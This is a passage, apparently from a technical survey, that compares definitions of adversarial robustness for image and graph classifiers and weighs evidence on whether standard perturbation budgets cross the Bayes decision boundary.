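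As the budget grows without limit, the nearest-neighbour classifier is the only one with a perfect score on the training data, apart from ties on the edges of cells. Kim and colleagues therefore describe their measure as agreement with this classifier. They assume that each input has only one possible class and do not consider how well the classifier does on new data. Without that assumption, the measure can rank a less accurate classifier above the Bayes classifier. With many samples from the clinic, a patient in the mixed zone has a different diagnosis from the nearest training patient 32% of the time. The nearest-neighbour classifier therefore has a clean error of 6.4%, compared with the Bayes error of 4%.

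### Robustness past the true boundary

Excluding perturbations that change the true class hides any errors a classifier makes by keeping its old answer across the boundary. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, call this over-robustness and measure it separately. A perturbed input is over-robust if the classifier agreed with the reference on the original input and the perturbation changes the reference's answer but not the classifier's.

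Gosch and colleagues study the classification of nodes in a graph. Each node has features, and the adversary may add or remove a limited number of the node's edges. People can tell whether an altered photograph still shows a cat, but they can't easily tell whether a node in an altered graph still belongs to its original class. Gosch and colleagues therefore generated synthetic graphs for which they could compute the Bayes classifier.

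Each graph has 1,000 nodes in two equally likely classes. Two nodes share an edge with probability 0.63% if they belong to the same class and 0.15% if they don't, so a typical node has about four edges. The features are normally distributed, and the distance K between the class means, in standard deviations, sets how informative they are. At K = 0.5, the Bayes classifier is right 59.0% of the time from the features alone and 90.3% with the edges. At K = 5, it is right 99.3% of the time from the features alone.

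A few edges can change a node's most probable class. Each edge to a node of class 1 multiplies the odds of class 1 over class 0 by about 4.2. Suppose a new node has three edges to class 1 and one to class 0. If we ignore its features, the odds are about 18 to 1 in favour of class 1. Two more edges to class 0 make the odds even, and a third makes class 0 more probable.

At K = 1, adding one edge to the other class changed the Bayes classifier's answer for 9.1% of test nodes, and adding three changed it for 46.8%. When the adversary could add up to two more edges than the node already had, the answer changed for 99.4%. A classifier that is fully robust at these budgets, which are common in research on graphs, must often be wrong about the perturbed graph.

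To measure over-robustness, Gosch and colleagues count how many edge changes a classifier withstands, divide by the number of edges the node has, and average over the test nodes. Let R(f) be this average when every change counts, and R(f, g) the average when only changes that preserve the answer of the Bayes classifier g count. Then

$$R^{\text{over}} = 1-\frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}.$$

If a classifier keeps the same prediction for a node after four edges are added, but the Bayes classifier's prediction changes at the third, only the first two edges count toward the classifier's robustness, and its over-robustness is 50%.

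In the main experiment, the attack could make as many changes as the target node had edges, and it linked the target to nodes of the other class with the most similar features. At K = 0.5, over-robustness was 30.3% for a graph convolutional network, a standard model that combines a node's features with those of its neighbours. Over-robustness fell to 20.9% when Gosch and colleagues added label propagation, which spreads the known labels of training nodes along the edges. Adding label propagation did not reduce test accuracy and often made the networks more robust to perturbations that preserve the class.

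The figures depend heavily on the attack. Under the stronger attack Nettack, over-robustness for the same network at K = 0.5 was 11.4%, because its predictions changed after fewer perturbations. If a network ignores the edges, its predictions never change, and the over-robustness of such a network under the weaker attack was 43% at K = 0.1. The rankings of models by ordinary robustness and by class-preserving robustness agreed when the attack was strong, but could differ considerably when it was weak.

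For real graphs the Bayes classifier is unknown, so Gosch and colleagues could only look for similar patterns. In Cora-ML, a network of scientific papers linked by citations, they added edges to papers that had only one. For the median paper, a graph convolutional network's prediction stayed the same after more than ten edges were added. This suggests over-robustness, but nobody has shown how many added edges it takes to change a paper's true class.

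Gosch and colleagues also prove that penalising both kinds of mistake doesn't conflict with accuracy. Their objective adds weighted penalties for adversarial examples and over-robust examples to the clean error:

$$R(f)+\lambda\big[\lambda_1 R_{\text{adv}}(f)+\lambda_2 R_{\text{over}}(f)\big].$$

The last two terms are the probabilities that the adversary can produce an example of each kind. If the reference is a Bayes classifier, both of its penalties are zero, so every minimiser is a Bayes classifier, as in the theorem of Suggala and colleagues. The result covers one new node added to a fully labelled graph, and it assumes that the model is flexible enough to represent a Bayes classifier.

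The additional penalty does not change the best achievable classifier, but it can distinguish between worse ones. For example, a constant classifier has no adversarial examples, but it is over-robust on every input that it classifies correctly and whose true class the adversary can change.

### A correct answer that changes within the ball

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, don't restrict the adversary any further. They compare the model's prediction at a perturbed input with the true class probabilities at that input, not with those at the original. With p for the true probabilities, q for the model's, and B(x) for the ball around x, the usual robust error and their self-consistent robust error (SCORE) are

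$$\mathbb{E}\max_{x'\in B(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot|x)\,\|\,q(\cdot|x')\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\max_{x'\in B(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot|x')\,\|\,q(\cdot|x')\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only if they are equal. A model that predicts the true probabilities everywhere therefore has a SCORE of zero, the lowest possible value. The same model's usual robust error is above zero whenever the true probabilities vary within the ball, and another model may have a lower usual robust error.

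This happens in the clinic with a budget of 0.05, if we replace KL with the absolute difference in the predicted probability of disease. The true probabilities have a usual robust error of 0.10. Suppose a smoother model predicts 50% between 0.45 and 0.55 and the true probabilities elsewhere. Its usual robust error is lower, at 0.08, even though its predictions in that range are off by 30 percentage points. SCORE reverses the order, giving the smoother model an error of 0.06 and the true probabilities an error of zero.

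Minimising SCORE directly requires knowing how the true probabilities change around each input. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate this, but the estimates were too noisy to use. They found a way round the problem by replacing KL with a distance D that obeys the triangle inequality. Let C be the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within the ball, as measured by D. Then

$$|R_{\text{usual}}-C| \;\le\; R_{\text{SCORE}} \;\le\; R_{\text{usual}}+C.$$

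Because of the upper bound, reducing the usual error also limits SCORE. But once the usual error falls below C, the lower bound starts to rise because the model is smoother than the truth. In a synthetic example with C at about 0.12, SCORE began to increase when the usual error reached roughly that value, even as the usual error kept falling. Pang and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why long adversarial training can make networks perform worse on test data.

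Plain distances trained poorly in practice, so the experiments used squared error, for which a similar bound holds. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, switching TRADES from KL to squared error raised a small network's clean accuracy from 81.5% to 83.5% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.1% to 49.4%. The two versions also used different learning rates. With a larger network and a million generated training images, squared error raised clean accuracy from 86.0% to 88.1% and robust accuracy from 60.7% to 61.5%. The networks still trained on the whole ball without information about how the true probabilities change inside it, so the gains support squared error as a training loss more than they support the new definition.

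For testing, Pang and colleagues assume that the most probable class stays the same throughout the ball, even if its probability changes. SCORE then gives the usual measure of robust accuracy. Without this assumption, a test based on SCORE would count any disagreement with the Bayes classifier inside the ball as an error. For two classes, these errors would include both the adversarial examples and the over-robust examples of Gosch and colleagues.

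### The permitted sets on one line

Suppose data can occur anywhere on a line, with class +1 more probable above 0 and class −1 below it. A data point of class +1 is at 0.3. The training set also contains a sample of class −1 at −0.1 and another sample of class +1 at 0.7. With a budget of 0.5, the proposals permit these perturbed inputs:

| Proposal | Permitted inputs | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
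| Fixed ball | −0.2 to 0.8 | Budget |
| Suggala and colleagues; Kim and Wang | 0 to 0.8 | Bayes boundary and budget |
| Chowdhury and Urner, by definition | 0 to 0.6 | Distance to the Bayes boundary |
| Chowdhury and Urner, from samples, c = 1/2 | 0.1 to 0.5 | Half the distance to the sample at −0.1 |
| Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri | Above 0.15 | Distance to the region of class −1 |
| Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, by definition | 0.1 to 0.5 | Both samples |
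| Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, in the algorithm | Above 0.1 | Sample at −0.1 |
| Kim and colleagues | 0.1 to 0.5 | Both samples and budget |
| Gosch and colleagues, adversarial examples | 0 to 0.8 | Bayes boundary and budget |
| Gosch and colleagues, over-robust examples | −0.2 to 0 | Bayes boundary and budget |
| Pang and colleagues | −0.2 to 0.8 | Budget, with a new correct answer below 0 |

Three of the sets run from 0.1 to 0.5 only because of where the samples are. If the sample at 0.7 were at 0.4, the full Voronoi cell would end at 0.35, but the ball of Chowdhury and Urner would stay the same.

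Moving the sample of class −1 has a larger effect. If it were at −0.7 instead of −0.1, all four sets that depend on samples would extend down to −0.2. A classifier would then have to predict +1 between −0.2 and 0, where class −1 is more probable. Sets built from samples avoid the trade-off on the training data, but they can still cross the Bayes boundary where samples are sparse.

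## Do the perturbation sizes in use reach the true boundary?

If almost no data points lie within the perturbation budget of the Bayes boundary (the margin condition), preventing the adversary from crossing that boundary has almost no effect. In that case, the accuracy that robust networks lose must have a cause other than perturbations that cross the boundary.

Under Chowdhury and Urner's bound, the best robust classifier loses no more clean accuracy than the share of data within the perturbation size of the Bayes boundary. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the network of Mądry and colleagues was 7.6 points less accurate on clean images than the ordinary network. The Bayes boundary can account for all of this loss only if at least 7.6% of images lie within 8/255 of it.

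### Distances between images of different classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the usual budgets fall well short of the boundary. They measured the l-infinity distance from every training image to the nearest training image of another class, and did the same for every test image. If even the closest pair is more than two budgets apart, the balls around images of different classes can't overlap. This was true of all four datasets they examined:

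| Dataset | Budget | Closest pair in the training set | Closest test and training image | Largest budget without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 (27/255) |
| SVHN | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 (12/255) |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 (23/255) |

The last column is half the closest distance in the training set. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet covers a selection of ImageNet's classes. The SVHN figure excludes three of the 73,257 training images: two copies of one image with conflicting labels, and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet had a similar handful of exceptions.

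Yang and colleagues then prove that separated classes allow a classifier with perfect clean and robust accuracy. For each class i they define a score

$$f_i(x) = \frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}(x, \text{class } i),$$

where r is half the distance between the closest classes, and the classifier picks the class with the lowest score. Moving an input by a distance t changes its distance to any class by at most t, so it changes each score by at most t/r. Mathematicians call a function locally Lipschitz with constant L if moving a short distance t from a point changes the output by at most L times t. Here L is 1/r.

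For the CIFAR-10 training images, r is 0.106. A training image of a cat has a score of 0 for "cat" and at least 2 for every other class. A perturbation of 8/255 moves each score by at most 0.30, so the "cat" score is still at most 0.30 and the others are at least 1.70. The predicted class can't change until the perturbation reaches 0.106, where the scores for "cat" and another class could both be 1.

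In the data model of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, the classes overlap, and the allowed perturbation is as large as the distance between the class means of each weak feature. Yang and colleagues consider this unrealistic for images, where the usual perturbations are much smaller than the distances between classes. They conclude that current training methods cause the conflict between accuracy and robustness, and that it isn't inherent in image classification.

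### The case against the training methods

To find out what goes wrong in training, Yang and colleagues compared accuracy on training and test images. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 99.8% clean accuracy on its training images but 83.5% on test images. Ordinary training reached 93.8% on test images. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy against ten steps of PGD at 8/255 was about 93% on training images and 43.5% on test images. It was therefore close to fully accurate and robust on the training images, but most of the robustness didn't carry over to new ones.

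Kim and Wang also rule out class changes as the cause at this budget and point to limited network capacity instead. The 93% suggests that capacity isn't the whole explanation, since this network was large enough to fit its training images robustly. A larger network might still do better on new images.

Yang and colleagues also estimated how fast each network's output changes near test images. The average rate was 426 after ordinary training, 26 after adversarial training and 13 after TRADES with a consistency weight of 6. Smoother networks were mostly more robust, but extra smoothness could lower clean accuracy. For example, raising the TRADES weight from 3 to 6 nearly halved the rate but lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 percentage points.

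If poor generalisation is the problem, standard remedies for it should help. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of TRADES with a weight of 3 from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Ordinary training with dropout reached 96.7% clean accuracy, so dropout removed about half of the loss. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the robust accuracy of TRADES with a weight of 6 from 48.6% to 52.3%, but clean accuracy hardly changed and remained 9 points below that of ordinary training. The experiment shows that training methods cause some of the loss, but it can't show that they cause all of it.

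On MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.1, TRADES training did not reduce the clean accuracy of the larger of two networks, which was 99.6% after TRADES training and 99.5% after ordinary training. Its robust accuracy after TRADES training was 98.7%.

### Separate samples and overlapping classes

Samples from different classes can be far apart even when the classes overlap. Suppose the clinic has only ten patients, with measurements 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. Neighboring measurements are 0.1 apart, so the sample passes the separation test at a budget of 0.05. Yet a tenth of the population lies within 0.05 of the Bayes boundary, and the Bayes error is 4%. A flexible classifier could be accurate and robust on all ten patients and still misdiagnose many new ones in the mixed zone. Overlapping classes can therefore produce the same gap between training and test accuracy that Yang and colleagues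 attribute to the training methods.

With thousands of patients, the clinic would fail the test because the gaps between measurements would shrink. Images have so many coordinates that they stay far apart even in a large dataset, especially under the l-infinity distance, which is the largest difference in any single coordinate. A distance of 0.212 means that two CIFAR-10 images differ by 54 steps in at least one of their 3,072 colour values. Most pairs of different photographs differ by at least that much, whatever they show. Apart from near-duplicates, the images would probably remain separated even if their labels were shuffled at random. The theorem would then imply that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for the shuffled labels too.

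Yang and colleagues concede that their measurements don't establish perfect accuracy and robustness for the underlying distribution. They argue that close pairs of different classes must at least be rare, because they found none between the test and training sets. But a test image can lie near the Bayes boundary without any training image of the other class nearby. Their classifier is also defined using the region of each class. If those regions are estimated from training images alone, a test image may be closest to an image of another class.

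Yang and colleagues point out that optimal-transport calculations like Pydi and Jog's give a lowest possible robust error of zero at typical perturbation sizes. The same objection applies to these calculations, because they too start from the distances between samples.

### Limits from the Bayes error

A different approach is to estimate the class distributions and calculate how much robust accuracy they allow. In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) reason that robustness requires every point in the ball around a data point to share its label, so they blur each class distribution by averaging it over the ball. Blurring can only increase the overlap between classes, so the Bayes error of the blurred data is never lower than that of the original data.

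Their estimate of the unavoidable robust error counts as errors all blurred data within the perturbation budget of the blurred Bayes boundary, and any data farther away that the Bayes classifier gets wrong. Their limit on certified robust accuracy, the share of inputs with a proof of robustness, is one minus this total.

Moons is a synthetic dataset of two crescent-shaped classes with known distributions. For perturbations of up to 0.15, blurring raised its Bayes error from 8.5% to 9.2%, and the limit on robust accuracy was 85.7%. A network trained for certified robustness reached 84.2%, just below the limit.

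For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a quarter of RobustBench's budget, the estimated limit on certified accuracy is 67.49%. The best result cited for comparison, from 2023, is 62.84%. If this estimate is right, even perturbations this small reach other classes for a large share of images.

The true distributions of photographs are unknown, so Zhang and Sun estimated those for CIFAR-10 by kernel density estimation. This method places a smooth bump on every training image and adds the bumps up, so the estimated overlap between classes depends on the bumps' width. For example, with one sample of class −1 at 0 and one of class +1 at 1, normal bumps with a standard deviation of 0.5 give a Bayes error of 15.9%, while a standard deviation of 0.1 gives practically none. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Without any bumps, the limit for these images at 2/255 would be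 100%, because balls of radius 0.008 can't overlap when the images are at least 0.212 apart. The 32.5 points missing from the estimated limit thus come from how the estimate fills the space between the images.

The formula can also underestimate the limit on robust accuracy even when the distributions are known. For the clinic with a budget of 0.05, it correctly gives an unavoidable robust error of 12%. In Kim and Wang's unit square, with 60% of the data in the right half and a budget of 0.1, it gives an error of 19.3% and so a limit of 80.7%, but the classifier with its threshold at 0.40 has a robust accuracy of 84%. The formula counts all data near the blurred boundary as unavoidable errors, whereas a classifier can lower its error by moving its boundary to where the data are sparser. The figure for CIFAR-10 is therefore an approximation, not a proven upper limit.

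Zhang and Sun reply to the separation argument by citing CIFAR-10H, a relabelled version of CIFAR-10 in which people disagreed about more than a third of the images. This disagreement is evidence that the Bayes error is above zero, but an image with dissenting votes can still have a clear most probable class, and the votes don't measure how far the image is from the boundary. Ambiguous images also lower the clean accuracy of ordinary networks, so ambiguity alone can't explain why robust networks have lower clean accuracy.

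A second paper by Zhang and Sun (2024), *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, relaxes the requirement by counting an input as robust if the network classifies it correctly and gives a different answer on at most a fraction κ of random points in the ball. With κ = 0.1 and a budget of 2/255, the best training method they tested achieved 90.6% on CIFAR-10, almost equal to the limit they calculate for this weaker requirement.

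Their theory explains why this limit is so much higher. If the best classifier for the weaker requirement meets it at an input, then it also gives the same answer throughout a smaller l-infinity ball of radius

$$\epsilon\big(1-(2\kappa)^{1/d}\big),$$

where d is the number of coordinates. With κ = 0.1 and two coordinates, this radius is 55% of the budget. With 3,072 coordinates it is about 0.05%, or roughly a thousandth of one colour step at 2/255. Ignoring a tenth of the ball therefore removes almost the entire limit for images. Even if the estimated distributions were right, then, the accuracy loss they predict would come from a small part of each ball, which an adversary can find but random noise would mostly miss.

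### Blends of other images

In *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones measure how close each CIFAR-10 training image is to the space between another class's samples. For each image, they take the 3,072 nearest images of another class, as many as an image has coordinates, and find the weighted average of them that is closest to the original image in l2 distance. They repeat this for all the other classes. The smallest distance in the dataset is their threshold R*.

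Half the l2 distance between the closest CIFAR-10 images of different classes is 1.375, but R* is 0.578. Half the distance between samples therefore overstates the safe perturbation size if a blend counts as having left the original class. On MNIST, the closest blend is at 1.654, which is farther than half the distance between the closest pair (1.199), so the blends add no restriction.

Blending images of dogs does not always produce an image of a dog. Kienitz and colleagues examined the blends within 1.375 of a CIFAR-10 image and found that most were strongly blurred versions of the original with no recognisable object. They conclude that training with perturbations larger than R* teaches a network to label such images, which amounts to adding wrong labels.

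The standard l2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, just below R*. For l-infinity budgets, Kienitz and colleagues calculate how many values an adversary must change by the full budget to exceed R* in l2 distance. At 8/255 the answer is 340. At 4/255 it is about 1,360, which is possible because the adversary may change all 3,072 colour values independently, although Kienitz and colleagues rule it out because an image has 1,024 pixels. The largest l2 distances the adversary can cover are 0.43 at 2/255, 0.87 at 4/255 and 1.74 at 8/255, so only the 2/255 budget stays below R*. To reach a blend, the difference between the image and the blend must also stay within the l-infinity budget at every value.

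R* also depends only on the image closest to a blend, so it doesn't measure how many others are nearly as close. CIFAR-10 has 450,000 pairs of a training image and another class, and only 132 of them have a blend within 1.375 of the image. These pairs involve at most 0.3% of the training images, far below the 7.6% that would explain the accuracy loss. Adding the 132 blends to the training set had no measurable effect on test accuracy.

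Kienitz and colleagues therefore tried a broader set of about 26,600 blends, each less than half as far from its image as that image's nearest neighbour in another class. Adding them with the original image's label lowered test accuracy and adding them with the other class's label raised it, except on SVHN, where both lowered it. This suggests that keeping an image's label on blends too far from it can do harm, but these blends can be much farther away than any perturbation within 8/255. The paper also gives two different values of R* for SVHN, 0.255 and 0.525, so it's unclear from the paper whether an l2 budget of 0.5 is safe there.

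### What people see in perturbed images

For images, the most direct test is to ask people whether a perturbation has changed the class. Suggala and colleagues give examples of such changes, using MNIST and CIFAR-10 images that Sharif and colleagues published in 2018. One adversary could alter 4.5% of an image's pixels by any amount, and another had an l2 budget of 6. That l2 budget is 12 times the standard one for CIFAR-10 and over three times the largest l2 change possible under an l∞ limit of 8/255. The examples show that perturbations within budgets that look small can change the class, but they don't show that this happens at the standard budgets.

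In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) searched for perturbations that change which digit people see. For each of 100 random MNIST test digits, their program slightly shifted and rotated images of other digits, found the one most similar to the original, and moved the original towards it within the perturbation budget. They also made some of the altered images by hand. An attack succeeded if more than 70% of the people who labelled the result agreed on a digit other than the original. The attacks limited perturbations by either the l-infinity norm or the l0 norm, which counts changed pixels.

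| Attack | Share of digits whose class changed for people |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| l0, automatic | 55% |
| l-infinity 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| l-infinity 0.3, manual | 26% |
| l-infinity 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| l-infinity 0.4, manual | 88% |

The shares are lower bounds on how often the ball contains another class, because an attack can fail even when the ball does contain one. The jump from 37% to 88% shows how much an automatic search can miss.

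Yang and colleagues found that MNIST training images from different classes are separated by more than twice a perturbation budget of 0.3. Yet changes within that budget can turn at least a fifth of digits into another digit. A gap between samples therefore doesn't guarantee that every perturbation within the budget preserves the true class. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem on MNIST by using a budget of 0.1.

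*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes an earlier study of the same kind, in which forty people labelled 100 images: 50 unaltered digits and 50 altered under an l0 or l-infinity limit. When an alteration changed the class people saw, the networks that were more robust to ordinary attacks agreed with people less often. Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern. One of their networks had a proven robust accuracy of at least 87% at 0.4, but it agreed with people on only 60% of the automatically altered digits and 12% of the manually altered ones.

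That network also shows that perturbations can reach the boundary people see without greatly reducing clean accuracy. It must classify at least 87% of unaltered digits correctly, even though the manual attack changed the class of 88% of digits at the same budget. The altered digits are rare or absent in real data, so a classifier can mislabel them without making more errors on real digits. Clean accuracy has to fall only if the balls around real data of one class overlap those around real data of another. On MNIST, excluding perturbations that change the class would therefore greatly alter what counts as a robust error, but could recover little clean accuracy.

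No budget would fix the mismatch between norms and human judgement. Tramèr and colleagues show two ImageNet photographs with the main object replaced by a pineapple or a strawberry, at l2 distances of 19 and 22 from the originals. Random noise of the same size leaves the original object recognisable, so a budget that permits the noise also permits replacing the object. They also prove that finding a distance that always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as the classification task, because a nearest-neighbour classifier using this distance would make no mistakes.

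Perturbation budgets don't match what people notice, either. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tested norms and other similarity measures in a behavioural experiment, and none matched people's judgement of when two images are just noticeably different. The best was a norm based on cubed pixel differences, which almost nobody uses for attacks, and even its results varied considerably. The experiment doesn't show where the true boundary is, because a visible change doesn't have to alter the class. But it is evidence against choosing a budget by norm alone and assuming that people will see no difference.

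### The answer for each dataset and budget

| Dataset and norm | Budget | Does the ball reach another class? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l-infinity | 0.1 | No sign of it | Distant samples, and no loss of clean accuracy in the larger network |
| MNIST, l-infinity | 0.3 | Yes, for at least a fifth of digits | People's labels |
| MNIST, l-infinity | 0.4 | Yes, for most digits | People's labels |
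| CIFAR-10, l2 | 0.5 | Probably not | Closest blend at 0.578 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 2/255 | Probably not | Blends out of reach; the Bayes-error limit suggests otherwise but depends on estimated densities |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 8/255 | Perhaps for a few images | Some blends possibly within reach, but no noticeable class changes according to Kim and Wang |
| SVHN, l-infinity | 8/255 | Unclear | Distant samples, but conflicting values for the closest blend |
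| ImageNet, l-infinity | 4/255 | Probably not | Distant samples in Restricted ImageNet |

The fruit photographs don't contradict the last row. At the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, a budget of 4/255 allows an l2 change of at most 6.1, about a third of the change the pineapple photograph required.

Most of the dispute about lost accuracy concerns CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and the evidence for that case is indirect. None of these human studies showed people CIFAR-10 images altered within 8/255 to change their class. The blends suggest that few images can change class within that distance, while the Bayes-error limit suggests that many can, but the blends rest on fewer assumptions about the space between samples. Unless a direct test finds class changes in at least 7.6% of images, the Bayes boundary can explain only part of the clean accuracy that Mądry and colleagues' network lost.

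## Is the Bayes classifier a sufficient standard of robustness?

No classifier has a lower constrained risk than the Bayes classifier, but the Bayes boundary can still run very close to the data. Where it does, an invisible perturbation can change the Bayes classifier's answer, and constrained risk doesn't count the change as an error. Also, where the data fill only part of the input space, many classifiers are equally accurate on the data, but some are much easier to fool than others.

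### When the most accurate classifier is fragile

Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, worked out when the Bayes classifier is fragile for two equally common classes that follow normal distributions. Its fragility depends on each class's covariance, which describes how widely the data spread in each direction. They count any change in the classifier's prediction as a successful attack, whether or not the true class has changed.

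Suppose both classes have the same spread in every direction, and that this spread is much smaller than the distance between their means. The Bayes boundary then lies halfway between the means, and almost every input is about half that distance from it. A smaller perturbation can't change the classifier's answer. This holds for any number of coordinates. Richardson and Weiss illustrate it with noisy copies of two face images, which have 49,152 values each. The adversary has to change the face visibly to fool the Bayes classifier.

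The Bayes classifier is fragile if one class varies very little in some direction in which the other varies much more. For example, if both classes have mean 0 in that direction, with standard deviations of 0.01 and 1, the Bayes classifier assigns an input to the narrow class only within 0.030 of zero, because the other class is denser everywhere else. It is right 98.7% of the time, but an adversary with a budget of 0.031 can push every input of the narrow class across the boundary. This raises the fixed-ball error to 52%, compared with 50% for a classifier that always gives the same answer. The constrained error of the Bayes classifier is still 1.3%.

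### Faces with a known Bayes boundary

A single normal distribution can't describe photographs, so Richardson and Weiss modelled each class as a mixture of many normal distributions. Each component is a thin, low-dimensional sheet in the space of images, with a little noise around it. They fitted one mixture to each class of real images and then drew new images from the mixtures. Because they knew both distributions exactly, they could compute the Bayes classifier for the new images.

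They built twelve face datasets from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as "smiling", and three datasets of digit pairs from MNIST. The artificial images are somewhat blurred but realistic. Networks trained on five of the artificial face datasets were on average only 5 percentage points less accurate on real photographs than networks trained on real ones.

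In the symmetric version of each dataset, every sheet has the same small amount of noise. If the sheets also have equal spreads, the Bayes classifier picks the class of the nearest sheet as the noise shrinks to zero. As in Yang and colleagues' proof for separated classes, an input is then safe from perturbations up to half the distance between the sheets of different classes. In the dataset of male and female faces, the average distance from an image to the nearest sheet of the other class was 6.2. Attacks on the Bayes classifier needed an average l2 perturbation of 3.3, close to half that distance.

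For the asymmetric version, Richardson and Weiss gave each class one extra component with much more noise. The average perturbation needed to change the classification fell from 3.3 to 0.9 for male and female faces, and from 3.0 to 0.5 for the digits 0 and 6. On faces, perturbations below about 1.5 were almost invisible, while those around 3 clearly changed the image.

In the asymmetric data, an invisible perturbation can change the Bayes classifier's label for a face from male to female, even though a person would still see the same face. Constrained risk then doesn't count a model's error on the perturbed face, which is a serious problem for a limit based on the Bayes boundary. Suggala and colleagues treat the human annotator as the Bayes classifier, and that assumption fails here. However, Richardson and Weiss added the noisy components themselves, so their experiment doesn't show that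 the Bayes classifier for real photographs is vulnerable to invisible perturbations.

### Networks that miss a robust optimum

A robust and almost perfectly accurate classifier exists for the symmetric datasets, so if a network trained on them is fragile, the data can't be the cause. Richardson and Weiss trained a convolutional neural network (CNN), the standard type for images, on each dataset. They also trained two support vector machines (SVMs), which are fitted to find the boundary with the widest margin. The linear SVM is limited to flat boundaries, while the radial basis function (RBF) SVM forms curved ones from bumps centred on training images.

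The table gives the average l2 perturbation in successful attacks on five of the datasets:

| Dataset | Bayes classifier | CNN | Linear SVM | RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy makeup | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Digits 0 and 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digits 4 and 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

The CNN had a clean accuracy of at least 98% on all 15 datasets, but on these faces it withstood little more than a quarter of the perturbation that the Bayes classifier did. Adding filters, layers or training images (up to a million) did not significantly improve this. The RBF SVM, trained on the same data, was much more robust and had a clean accuracy between 86% and 100%.

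The figures for the RBF SVM may be too high. The attacks had no size limit, so a thorough search should always succeed against a classifier that uses both labels. Yet 22% of the Eyeglasses images survived the attack on the RBF SVM, compared with none for the CNN. A search that misses some perturbations may also find larger ones than necessary for other images, and the averages cover only the successful attacks. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) also notes that RBF SVMs often assign "small pockets" of the space to one class and everything else to the other, so an input of the second class can seem robust only because the pockets are far away.

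On real images, the RBF SVM was again more robust than the CNN, but not always as accurate. For pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, its clean accuracy was on average 7% lower. Richardson and Weiss searched only minimally for good settings, so a better-tuned SVM might match the CNN's accuracy.

They also trained CNNs with TRADES on the symmetric datasets. Only one setting of its consistency weight produced a robust network, and that network was much less accurate than the Bayes classifier or the RBF SVM. The loss of clean accuracy can't come from a conflict between accuracy and robustness in the data, because the Bayes classifier achieves both. This supports Yang and colleagues' view that training methods cause at least part of the loss on real photographs.

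### Equally accurate classifiers with different robustness

The Bayes classifier is a single standard only where data can occur. According to Petersen and Zech, a Bayes classifier has no adversarial examples if every input that shows either class can occur as data, because it then agrees with the ground truth on all such inputs. If some of these inputs never occur, it can disagree with the ground truth on them, and an adversary can use them.

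A simplified version of their example shows how little the data may restrict the classifier. Suppose all data lie on a horizontal line from −1 to 1 in a plane, and class +1 is to the right of 0. A vertical boundary through 0 classifies every data point correctly, and so does a boundary through 0 at only 3 degrees to the data line, so both give Bayes classifiers. But a data point at 1 is 1 unit from the vertical boundary and only about 0.05 from the tilted one.

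The fixed-ball standard can also leave a choice between classifiers. In Frank's examples, the tied classifiers have the same robust error but different clean errors, whereas Bayes classifiers always have the same clean error and can differ enormously in robustness.

Suggala and colleagues prove in Theorem 7 that ordinary training can produce a fragile classifier. In their model, only k of an input's d coordinates vary, and the remaining d − k are zero in all data. A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight and uses the sign of the sum as its prediction. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes each weight in proportion to the values of its coordinate in the data, so a weight on a coordinate that is always zero keeps its random starting value.

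Suppose the only informative coordinate has mean +2 in one class and −2 in the other, with variance 1. The logistic loss leads to a weight of 4 on it, so the score is typically about 8 in favour of the correct class. Suppose also that there are 10,000 empty coordinates, whose starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.01 and an average size of 0.008. On unperturbed data they contribute nothing, and the clean error is 2.3%, which is the Bayes error. (Suggala and colleagues write that the clean error is zero, but this can only mean zero above the Bayes error, since normal distributions overlap.)

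An adversary with an l-infinity budget of 0.2 can change all the empty coordinates at once and shift the score by 10,000 × 0.008 × 0.2 = 16, which reverses the answer for about 95% of inputs. A classifier with zero weights on the empty coordinates is just as accurate, and this attack doesn't change its answer. With a million empty coordinates and correspondingly smaller starting weights, a budget of 0.02 has the same effect.

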